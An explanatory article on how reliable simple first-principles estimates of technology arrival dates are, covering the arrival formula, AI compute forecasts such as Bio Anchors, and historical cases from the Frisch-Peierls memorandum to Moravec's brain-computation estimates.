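# How reliable are simple first-principles estimates of when transformative technologies will arrive?

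## What is a first-principles estimate of when a technology will arrive?

A first-principles estimate is a forecast calculated from a few physical or economic quantities, with an explicit argument linking them to the outcome. To estimate when a technology will arrive, the forecaster works out what it needs, compares that with what engineers have now, and measures how fast the gap is closing. For a flying machine, the quantity might be engine power per kilogram. For artificial intelligence, it is usually the amount of computation used to train a system. These estimates are easy to make and check, and they can cover technologies with no close precedent. People disagree about how far to trust the dates, most of all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work.

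### The arrival formula

The calculation needs three numbers. The requirement, R, is the amount of some scarce resource that the technology needs. The present level, C, is the amount available today, and g is the factor by which that amount grows each year. After t years the available amount is C × gᵗ, and the technology becomes feasible when this reaches R. Solving for t gives:

years to arrival = log(R/C) / log(g)

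The logarithms can have any base, as long as both have the same one. Base ten is convenient because log(R/C) is then the number of factors of ten between the present level and the required one.

If a hypothetical technology needs a million times today's capacity, and capacity grows tenfold every four years, the wait is 24 years, because a million is six factors of ten. The formula gives the same answer. Tenfold growth in four years is a yearly factor of about 1.78, the logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 6 divided by 0.25 is 24. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this step "simple division" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), though strictly the forecaster divides one logarithm by another. Dividing the million itself by 1.78 would give a wait of more than half a million years.

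In forecasts of AI, g is usually a product of several growth rates. Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Each year, chips deliver more FLOP per dollar and developers spend more. Algorithmic progress also reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters multiply physical computation by the gain from better algorithms to get what they call effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the hardware gain at about 1.5x a year, and the growth in computation for the largest training runs, which includes both that gain and higher spending, at about 4x. Better algorithms bring the total to about 10x a year, which is at the lower end of published estimates. At that rate log(g) equals 1, so the wait in years equals the number of missing orders of magnitude, and the gap that took 24 years to close in the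 invented example would close in six.

### Hidden assumptions

The arithmetic is the safe part. For the 24 years to be right, several things outside the formula also have to hold.

The forecast depends on getting the requirement, R, right, but nobody has yet built the technology, so forecasters take R from theory or from an analogy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI, Bio Anchors, for example, used the computation in brains and in evolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures and how. R can also be too high because there is a way to build the technology that requires less. A breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make most of the expected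 computation unnecessary, and the technology would then arrive earlier than forecast.

The estimate also depends on the requirement being enough, once met, to produce the technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that Cotra's method treats computation as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can serve as a proxy for the arrival date. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Cotra wrote her report, concedes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that computation probably isn't the only major blocker. He writes that developers also need researchers, experiments and some way to give a system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and that providing those tries might prove prohibitively hard. But he argues that once computation is plentiful, people will have strong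 incentives to remove whatever bottleneck remains, and decades of work will go into it. That seems a fair reason to expect the technology eventually, but it is a much weaker reason to expect it in the year when computation reaches the required level.

The estimate assumes that growth continues at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, taken from a press report, to project that the company's computation will grow at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A single g can't describe this growth. In the invented example, suppose capacity grows tenfold every four years for the first 12 years and then tenfold every eight. The last three orders of magnitude then take 24 years instead of 12, so the technology arrives in year 36.

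Finally, somebody has to build the technology, and it can be affordable for years before anyone pays for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, avoided this problem in its questions about particular tasks. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. But a forecaster who wants an actual arrival date must either argue that the incentives are strong or add a delay.

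### Other kinds of forecast

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, sorted predictions about AI by method. A causal model derives the outcome from facts about the situation, so different facts would give a different outcome. In these terms, a first-principles estimate is a causal model with very few parts. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, and the "outside view" is based on how similar cases went. Other predictions rest on philosophical argument or on the predictor's standing.

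Trend extrapolation is the method most similar to a first-principles estimate. The standard example is Moore's law, the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. To get an arrival date from a trend, the forecaster has to choose a threshold for it to cross, and the arithmetic is then the same as in the arrival formula. Sarma and colleagues cite the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes in half of its attempts. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anyone can calculate when that curve reaches one month, but the curve alone gives no reason why the doubling should continue or why one month should matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* offers a reason for the doubling to continue by tying the growth of the time horizon to the growth of computation in a fixed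 ratio, so that a slowdown in one produces a proportional slowdown in the other. First-principles estimates also rely on extrapolation, since their g is nearly always a measured trend that the forecaster has carried forward.

A detailed model has many interacting parameters and usually runs as a computer simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, predicts dates for milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Other models are simpler than this but more complex than a one-line formula. One is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It describes the automation of AI research with a few parameters, including the returns to extra labour and how easily capability gains lead to further automation. The parameter values rest on assumptions that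 are "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so the model's inputs include expert judgement.

Forecasts can also rely on judgement alone, as in a survey or on a platform that pools the predictions of many forecasters. A forecaster using base rates looks at how often, or how quickly, comparable things have happened. This requires a defensible choice of what counts as comparable, but no account of the mechanism behind them. Many forecasts combine several of these methods. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who grouped biological evolution, technology and computing as instances of one pattern, built a causal model on that grouping, used Moore's law as an input, and relied on his own expertise as the main evidence that the result was accurate.

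The distinctions are useful because they show a critic where to push. With a causal model one can dispute R or g separately and see what happens to the date, whereas a bare trend line offers few such handles, and an expert's hunch almost none. (The same 2012 paper is better known for its finding that experts' dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded the method behind each prediction and not the predictor's expertise. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sarma and colleagues, who disclose that language models drafted most of their text, repeat the finding in 2026 all the same.)

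### What counts as arrival

R depends on what the forecaster means by the technology. In the invented example, a definition that required a hundred times more capacity would add eight years to the wait if nothing else changed. The range of reasonable definitions is fairly narrow for an aeroplane or a bomb but very wide for advanced AI.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), defines it as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate scientific and technological advancement. His 2016 definition required a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI is defined by abilities, but there is no agreement on which ones. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Grace and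 colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which they define as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, asked its new sample of respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", also abbreviated HLMI, which required machines to outperform the median paid worker at only about 90% of economically relevant tasks. Two forecasts of "HLMI" may therefore be predicting different things.

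Differences in definition can shift a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the set about labour began by asking about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

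Forecasters also differ on which stage counts as a technology's arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

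### Possible, within a range, or in a given year

A single calculation can support three claims of very different strength, and each needs its own test.

The weakest claim is that the technology is possible at all. In the formula, this means that R is finite and no physical limit keeps C from reaching it. The claim is true if anyone ever builds the technology, however late. Only showing that the technology is impossible would refute it, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines.

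A claim about a range of dates is riskier and more useful. If the invented technology might need anything from a hundred thousand to a hundred million times today's capacity, the same growth rate puts its arrival between 20 and 32 years away. The claim succeeds if the technology arrives within the range and the range is narrow enough to exclude dates that informed people took seriously. "Some time before the year 3000" would be too wide to meet the second condition. Karnofsky uses Bio Anchors in this way, to set bounds. He doesn't treat its output as the most likely year because it leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, whereas a climate model, as he understands it, tries to include every major factor in its best guess of a temperature. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100, and said he would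 struggle to understand anyone whose figure for 2060 was below 25% or above 75%.

The strongest claim names a year. It succeeds if the technology arrives in that year, or within a margin that the forecaster fixed beforehand. Suppose the invented technology arrives in year 31. The claim that it was possible and the range of 20 to 32 years were both correct, but the forecast of year 24 was seven years too early. Even when the date is correct, the inputs need checking, because overestimates of R and g can offset each other.

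### Medians, and what one outcome can test

Careful forecasters seldom give a single year. They assign probabilities across many years and report points on that distribution, most often the median, which is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Readers can easily mistake the median for a prediction that the event will happen that year. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If HLMI arrived in 2030, 17 years before the median, that would not be strong evidence against the forecast, which gave it a more than 10% chance of arriving by then.

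The median is also less reliable than a single year makes it look, because it depends on how the question was asked. Half the respondents were asked in what year the probability of HLMI would reach a given level, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half were asked how probable HLMI was by fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

One outcome does little to test a forecast of this kind. Suppose one forecaster gives the invented technology a 50% chance of arriving by year 24, another gives it 25%, and it arrives in year 20. The first forecaster gave that outcome twice the probability, so an observer who had trusted both equally should now favour the first by two to one. Ten independent outcomes of the same sort would raise the odds to about a thousand to one, but a single one could easily be luck. A single outcome is decisive only when a forecaster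 thought it very unlikely; if the second forecaster had said 1%, the odds would be fifty to one.

Sarma and colleagues note that there is no outcome yet against which to score AGI forecasts. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Even when AGI arrives, it will provide only one outcome for scoring all the forecasts. Critics can check the inputs sooner, because new data on the growth factor come in every year.

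## How did such estimates turn out for earlier technologies?

Anyone can now compare the old calculations for aircraft, rockets and the atomic bomb with what happened. Most of the famous ones estimated a requirement, the R of the arrival formula, to show that a machine could or could not work. Few named a year, so checking them is a better test of claims about possibility than of claims about dates.

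### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and a block of it can't sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls (1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*) considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, a possibility they thought others had overlooked.

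When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which this splitting, called fission, produces neutrons as fast as they escape. Peierls published a theory of critical mass in 1939 but put in no numbers because physicists knew the inputs only roughly, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains.

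The size of the critical sphere depends on the mean free path, the average distance that a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

mean free path = 1 / (nσ)

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed that almost every collision causes fission and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, which gave a critical radius of 0.8 times the mean free path. They took a cross-section of 10 barns (10⁻²³ square centimetres) and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. The mean free path was then 2.6 cm, the critical radius 2.1 cm and the critical mass 600 grams. They suggested about a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

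The modern value for the critical mass is 46 kg, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate, according to Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). The error came mainly from the fission cross-section, which they took to be 10 barns but is about 1.2. Chadwick suspects that a Paris measurement misled them. It gave 10 to 11 barns for all collisions in natural uranium, whether or not they caused fission. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that 10 barns was not an unreasonable choice at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is more critical. It puts the assumed cross-section at twenty times the value then known, and adds that the memorandum ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it, although physicists already knew that scattering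 was common.

The calculated mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so an eightfold overestimate of the cross-section should have made the answer more than 500 times too small. Two other mistakes partly offset this. Scattering keeps neutrons inside the sphere for longer, and the metal is denser than they assumed, both of which reduce the mass needed.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate owed something to luck. In 1939 the American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium, and his result implied a cross-section for uranium-235 of about 0.4 barns. Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of it, which Mark Chadwick finds strange, since it appeared in a paper they did know. In their formula, 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes, so the best measurement available would have given them good reason to drop the idea. James Chadwick, Britain's leading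 nuclear physicist, noticed soon afterwards that Tuve's result conflicted with theirs. He guessed that Tuve's figure was too low, because it was far below the geometrical area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. The true value lies between these two figures, and he set up a programme at Liverpool, with Frisch, to measure it.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass far too low but its analysis fundamentally sound. The reasoning does seem right, since the problem is correctly defined by the balance between neutrons produced and neutrons lost. The conclusion that a bomb was practicable also held across most of the plausible range of critical masses, because an aircraft can carry 46 kg of uranium nearly as easily as 600 grams.

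The practical details held up less well. A bare one-kilogram sphere would not have exploded. The memorandum estimated that about 100,000 separation tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take ten days to produce enough for a one-kilogram bomb and fifteen months for a 46 kg sphere. A heavy casing that reflects neutrons back into the uranium can reduce the amount needed to a little less than half of the bare critical mass. Frisch and Peierls also thought that thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature to separate the two kinds of uranium, was the only method that could produce such amounts. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, made its first highly enriched uranium with a different method, based on the mass spectrograph.

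Later estimates, which Mark Chadwick collects, moved around a good deal before they settled:

| Estimate | Critical mass of a bare uranium-235 sphere |
|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee (Britain), summer 1941 | 9 kg "most likely", 43 kg "pessimistic" |
| US National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2–100 kg |
| Breit and Oppenheimer, February 1942 | 5 kg |
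| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 46 kg |

The academy's range contained the true value, but its upper end was fifty times its lower end. The MAUD Committee, which the British government created after the memorandum, gave a narrower range that just missed the true value. Oppenheimer's estimate of 60 kg is less impressive than it looks, because his stated formula and inputs give 77 kg. Mark Chadwick attributes the accuracy of the early Los Alamos figures to errors that happened to cancel out.

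The claim that a bomb was possible therefore held through every revision. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if somebody could supply pure uranium-235. The memorandum gave no date, but the MAUD Committee expected material for a first bomb by the end of 1943, which was about a year and a half too early.

### Heisenberg at Farm Hall

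On 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. One of them was Werner Heisenberg, the most prestigious scientist in the German uranium programme. That evening he explained to the chemist Otto Hahn how large a uranium bomb would have to be. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints the conversation with a commentary on the physics.

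Heisenberg reasoned that a large explosion needs about 10²⁴ fissions. If every fission produces two neutrons, the number of fissions doubles each generation and reaches about 10²⁴ after 80 generations. He modeled a neutron's path as a random walk of 80 steps, each equal to a mean free path of 6 cm. The typical distance from start to end of such a walk is the step length times the square root of the number of steps, here 6 × √80, or about 54 cm. He took that as the bomb's radius and said the bomb would weigh "about a ton". A uranium sphere of that size weighs about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

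The slip in arithmetic matters less than the flaw in Heisenberg's method. The sphere only has to produce neutrons faster than they leak out, so it need not be large enough to contain all of a neutron's descendants. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, the correct equation has one term for neutrons diffusing away and another for the build-up of new ones, and Heisenberg in essence left out the second. Better data would not have helped him, because with the actual mean free path between fissions, about 17 cm, his method gives a bomb of nearly 300 tons. Frisch and Peierls's argument was sound and only their number was wrong, so new measurements steadily improved their estimate.

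Eight days later, Heisenberg lectured to his fellow prisoners and got the theory more or less right. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) reports that his critical radius was now 6.2 cm. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 19 kg. By then he knew that a working bomb had been dropped from an aircraft.

Historians disagree about what Heisenberg had known during the war. When he told Hahn on 6 August 1945 that the critical mass was about two tons, Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms. An unsigned report to German Army Ordnance in 1942 gave 10 to 100 kilograms, and Meyer and Schwarz believe that Heisenberg was responsible for that figure. They suggest that he hid his knowledge at Farm Hall to keep it as a bargaining chip, and used the random-walk argument because a chemist could follow it. Gottstein, a former colleague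 of Heisenberg's, thinks it more likely that he had made only a rough estimate and forgotten it (*Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, 2016). The physicist Hans Bethe concluded in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945. Bernstein and Cassidy agree, and call it absurd to think that he was concealing a deeper understanding. Heisenberg himself told Hahn that he had never worked it out, because he never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235. His account is the simplest explanation, but it does not show how the 1942 figure was derived.

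His doubt about separation probably did more than the critical mass to shape the German forecast. In June 1942 the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build a bomb with the resources at hand in less than three to five years, according to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in the collection German History in Documents and Images. The United States built one just over three years later, so the German estimate of the time needed was about right, but the researchers misjudged how much an adversary would be willing to spend. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said they would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men, and Hahn said he had thought a bomb would take another twenty years.

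### Powered flight

Simon Newcomb, a prominent American astronomer, argued against practical aeroplanes in magazine articles in 1901 and 1903. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He thought a machine big enough for a person would need some new metal or some new force. The Wright brothers flew about two months after the second article.

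Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also depends on speed:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and angle, so a wing that carries twice the load per square metre can stay up by flying √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, the power needed per kilogram of aircraft in level flight is proportional to speed, so it also rises by 41%. Larger size does require more power per kilogram, but an engine can supply it. Newcomb also assumed that a large machine would be an enlarged copy of a small one. The Wrights instead built a light frame of wood, cloth and wire with a large wing area, so each square metre carried about 7 kg, roughly half the load on an albatross's wing.

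The same physics gives a requirement that a forecaster could have tracked:

power = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio)

The Wrights' aeroplane and its pilot had a mass of about 340 kg and flew at about 13 metres per second. If drag was an eighth of the weight, the propellers had to deliver 5.4 kilowatts, or 7 horsepower. If they wasted a quarter of the engine's output, the engine had to produce nearly 10 horsepower. The Wrights had hoped for 8 horsepower from their engine and got 12. Engine makers had been increasing power per kilogram for decades, so a forecaster could in principle have extended that trend to estimate when an engine would be powerful enough for its weight.

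Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, revived this argument in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that aeroplanes came shortly after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and suggests that computation might play the same role for AI. He says he wrote down the argument before collecting the engine data, so he counts the fit as a successful prediction. It deserves some credit, but less than a forecast made in 1890 would, because Kokotajlo knew when aeroplanes had arrived and chose the key variable with a century of aeronautics behind him. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose it over wing shape, materials and control without that knowledge.

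Samuel Langley's failure shows why that choice was hard. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, tested a piloted aeroplane twice in late 1903, and it fell into the Potomac both times. Its engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed only slightly more than the Wrights', so it had nearly four times as much power per kilogram. Langley had more than enough power, but his airframe was weak and his pilot had little means of controlling it, whereas the Wrights had spent years on control and had tested their wings in a wind tunnel. Because flight required enough engine power, an estimate based on power could give a rough earliest date, but it couldn't identify 1903 as the year or the Wrights as the builders. Newcomb's much stronger claim, that people could not fly with known materials and forces, was false.

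### A rocket to the Moon

In 1941 J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, published *Rocket Flight to the Moon* in the *Philosophical Magazine*. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at launch for every pound that it brought back. The calculation depends on a relation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903, now called the rocket equation:

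launch mass / final mass = e^(Δv / u)

Here Δv is the total change in speed the engines must provide over the journey, u is the speed of the exhaust, and e is about 2.718. Because Δv/u is the exponent, moderate errors in it have enormous effects. If the engines must provide 18 kilometres per second and the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the exponent is 6 and the rocket's initial mass must be about 400 times its final mass. With 30 kilometres per second and an exhaust speed of 2, the exponent is 15 and the initial mass must be more than three million times the final mass. Changing each input by less than a factor of two has made the answer about 8,000 times larger.

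A million tons to the pound corresponds to an exponent of about 21.5. Apollo 11 weighed about 600 times as much at launch as the capsule that returned in 1969, which corresponds to an exponent of 6.4. Campbell's exponent was too high by a factor of 3.4, and his launch mass by a factor of nearly four million. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), accepted the mathematics but blamed the assumptions. Campbell had chosen a wasteful path and a very low acceleration. A rocket that climbs slowly burns much of its fuel holding itself up. If its thrust is twice its weight, for example, half of that thrust only balances gravity.

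Campbell's equation was sound, as was Frisch and Peierls's reasoning, but his conclusion was much further from usable. The critical mass depends on the cube of the uncertain input, and a bomb was practicable over a wide range of masses. Campbell's result depended exponentially on his inputs and was far beyond what anyone could build. In the invented example of the arrival formula, where capacity grows tenfold every four years, an error as large as his, with the requirement four million times too high, would make the forecast date 26 years too late.

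### The population that was to become infinite

In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their estimate concerns population rather than technology, but it is the best-known example of extrapolating a simple growth law to its limit.

In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by a constant percentage each year. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that the percentage rises with the population, because more people who cooperate can find better ways to support still more people. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population N:

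dN/dt = N²/K

Here K is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls at the steady rate of 1/K a year. Anything that falls at a steady rate reaches zero on a definite date, t₀, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = K / (t₀ − t)

Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed the exponent to differ slightly from 1 and fitted the curve to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years, which gave N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99, where N is the population and t is the year. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since their margin of error was five and a half years either way.

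The formula also implies a growth rate of 0.99 / (2026.87 − t) in year t. The actual population figures below are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
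| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The world's population was above the forecast in 1980 and did not drop below it until the 1990s. But the mechanism the forecast assumed had failed long before then. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula needed it to keep rising. As people became richer and better educated and fewer of their children died, they chose to have smaller families, so extra resources no longer led to more people. In early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly 200 times the actual number.

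The 1960 forecast was wrong even allowing for its margin of error, and an infinite population was never possible. Its curve still summarised the past well. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Using output instead of population avoids the problem of falling birth rates. Roodman also added random shocks, so his model gives a distribution of dates rather than a single day. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that steady growth may not be the natural long-run path. Like the 1960 model, his fits a curve to history and can't predict a change in the process that produced that history.

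### Why famous cases mislead

These stories can't provide a meaningful success rate, because writers retell a calculation when it was spectacularly wrong or when it started something important. Clarke chose Newcomb and Campbell to illustrate a chapter on experts who had lacked nerve. Frisch and Peierls are famous because the bomb worked. No one would have written about a calculation that used an equally inaccurate value for the cross-section but pointed to a useless device.

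Suppose engineers make 200 such estimates, of which 180 are roughly right and 20 are badly wrong. If historians retell half of the bad ones and one in twenty of the good ones, readers will find ten failures and nine successes, and may conclude that the method fails about half the time when it fails one time in ten. An advocate of simple estimates can create the opposite bias by collecting the successes. The cases can still show how an estimate goes wrong. To learn how often estimates go wrong, researchers have to select forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, and then score all of them.

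### Scored forecasts

Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) evaluates a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century when they published it in 1967. Judges assessed all 100 and found fewer than half of the forecasts both correct and timely, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributed that higher share to steady trends in the underlying technology, which is encouraging for forecasts based on a measured growth rate. But the list consisted of expert judgements, so it tests first-principles estimates only indirectly.

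*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked whether and when events predicted in published forecasts had happened, and tested whether nine attributes of the forecasts affected their accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts, though, had the highest share of predicted events that took place. The researchers concluded that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

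That gives some support to calculating a date, but "quantitative methods" includes trend extrapolation and statistical models as well as arguments from physical requirements. The study also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is little evidence that errors cancel within a single estimate, because the forecasts for any one technology could all be wrong in the same direction. Carie Mullins, one of the study's four authors, had used the same approach in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a report for the US Department of Defense.

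In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) asked experts to judge 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 against the open literature. By several measures the forecasts were quite accurate, though here too accuracy depended on the field, differing significantly between technologies for gathering and processing information and those meant to have physical effects. This is the best evidence in this group that forecasts can be useful over decades. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a forecast that something will exist by 2020 is correct whether it appeared in 2001 or 2019. The forecasters may also have had an easier task than most, because governments plan and pay for new military equipment many years ahead.

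Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, hoped such exercises would show how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, but in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) he reported that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and some of the precise ones were hard to check for lack of information. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a confident mistake counted the same as a hesitant one. They often had little incentive to be accurate, and very few studies could show which factors had made a forecast good.

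He also found that most studies included no baseline, a simple rule whose predictions could be scored alongside the forecasts. Without one, a high score may only show that the questions were easy. For example, a 1967 forecast that computers would become much cheaper was right, but extending the existing trend would have given the same answer. Cost curves for energy technologies allow a fairer test, because the predictions and outcomes are both prices and researchers can run rival methods on the same data.

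## How have estimates based on the brain's computing power turned out for AI?

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Forecasters can estimate how many operations a second it performs, use that number as the requirement, R, in the arrival formula, and take the growth rate from the falling price of computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s, and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg later made their own. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) and Tom Davidson's model (2023) then reworked the argument to focus on the cost of training an AI system.

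### Moravec's estimates

In the 1970s many AI researchers believed they already had enough computing power. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, thought existing computers needed only the right programs. Moravec worked on robot vision, and his computer took hours to match two images, which human eyes do many times a second. He concluded that a humanlike machine would need about a million times more power.

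Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his forecast changed after that. He first estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations a second, when the computers in AI laboratories managed 10⁶. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years by connecting a million microprocessors, in an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the version he sold to the magazine *Analog* in 1978, suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The project that date depended on was never funded.

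For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec replaced the count of switches with a comparison to working programs. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, gives the later version of the calculation:

retina = 1 million detections × 10 times a second × 100 instructions each = 10⁹ instructions a second

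brain = 100,000 × retina = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, so this one choice changed R tenfold. He also checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no separate measurement of that share, so the comparison adds little support.

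Moravec based his growth rate on the price of computing. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he reports that the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Personal computers were then about a million times too weak. Closing that gap would take about 20 doublings, which is 20 years at the 1990s rate or 30 years at the 1980s rate, so Moravec expected it to close in two or three decades.

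| Version | Operations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s articles | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors | About ten years after a crash programme began |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 personal computer | About 2028 |
| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s, for the hardware |

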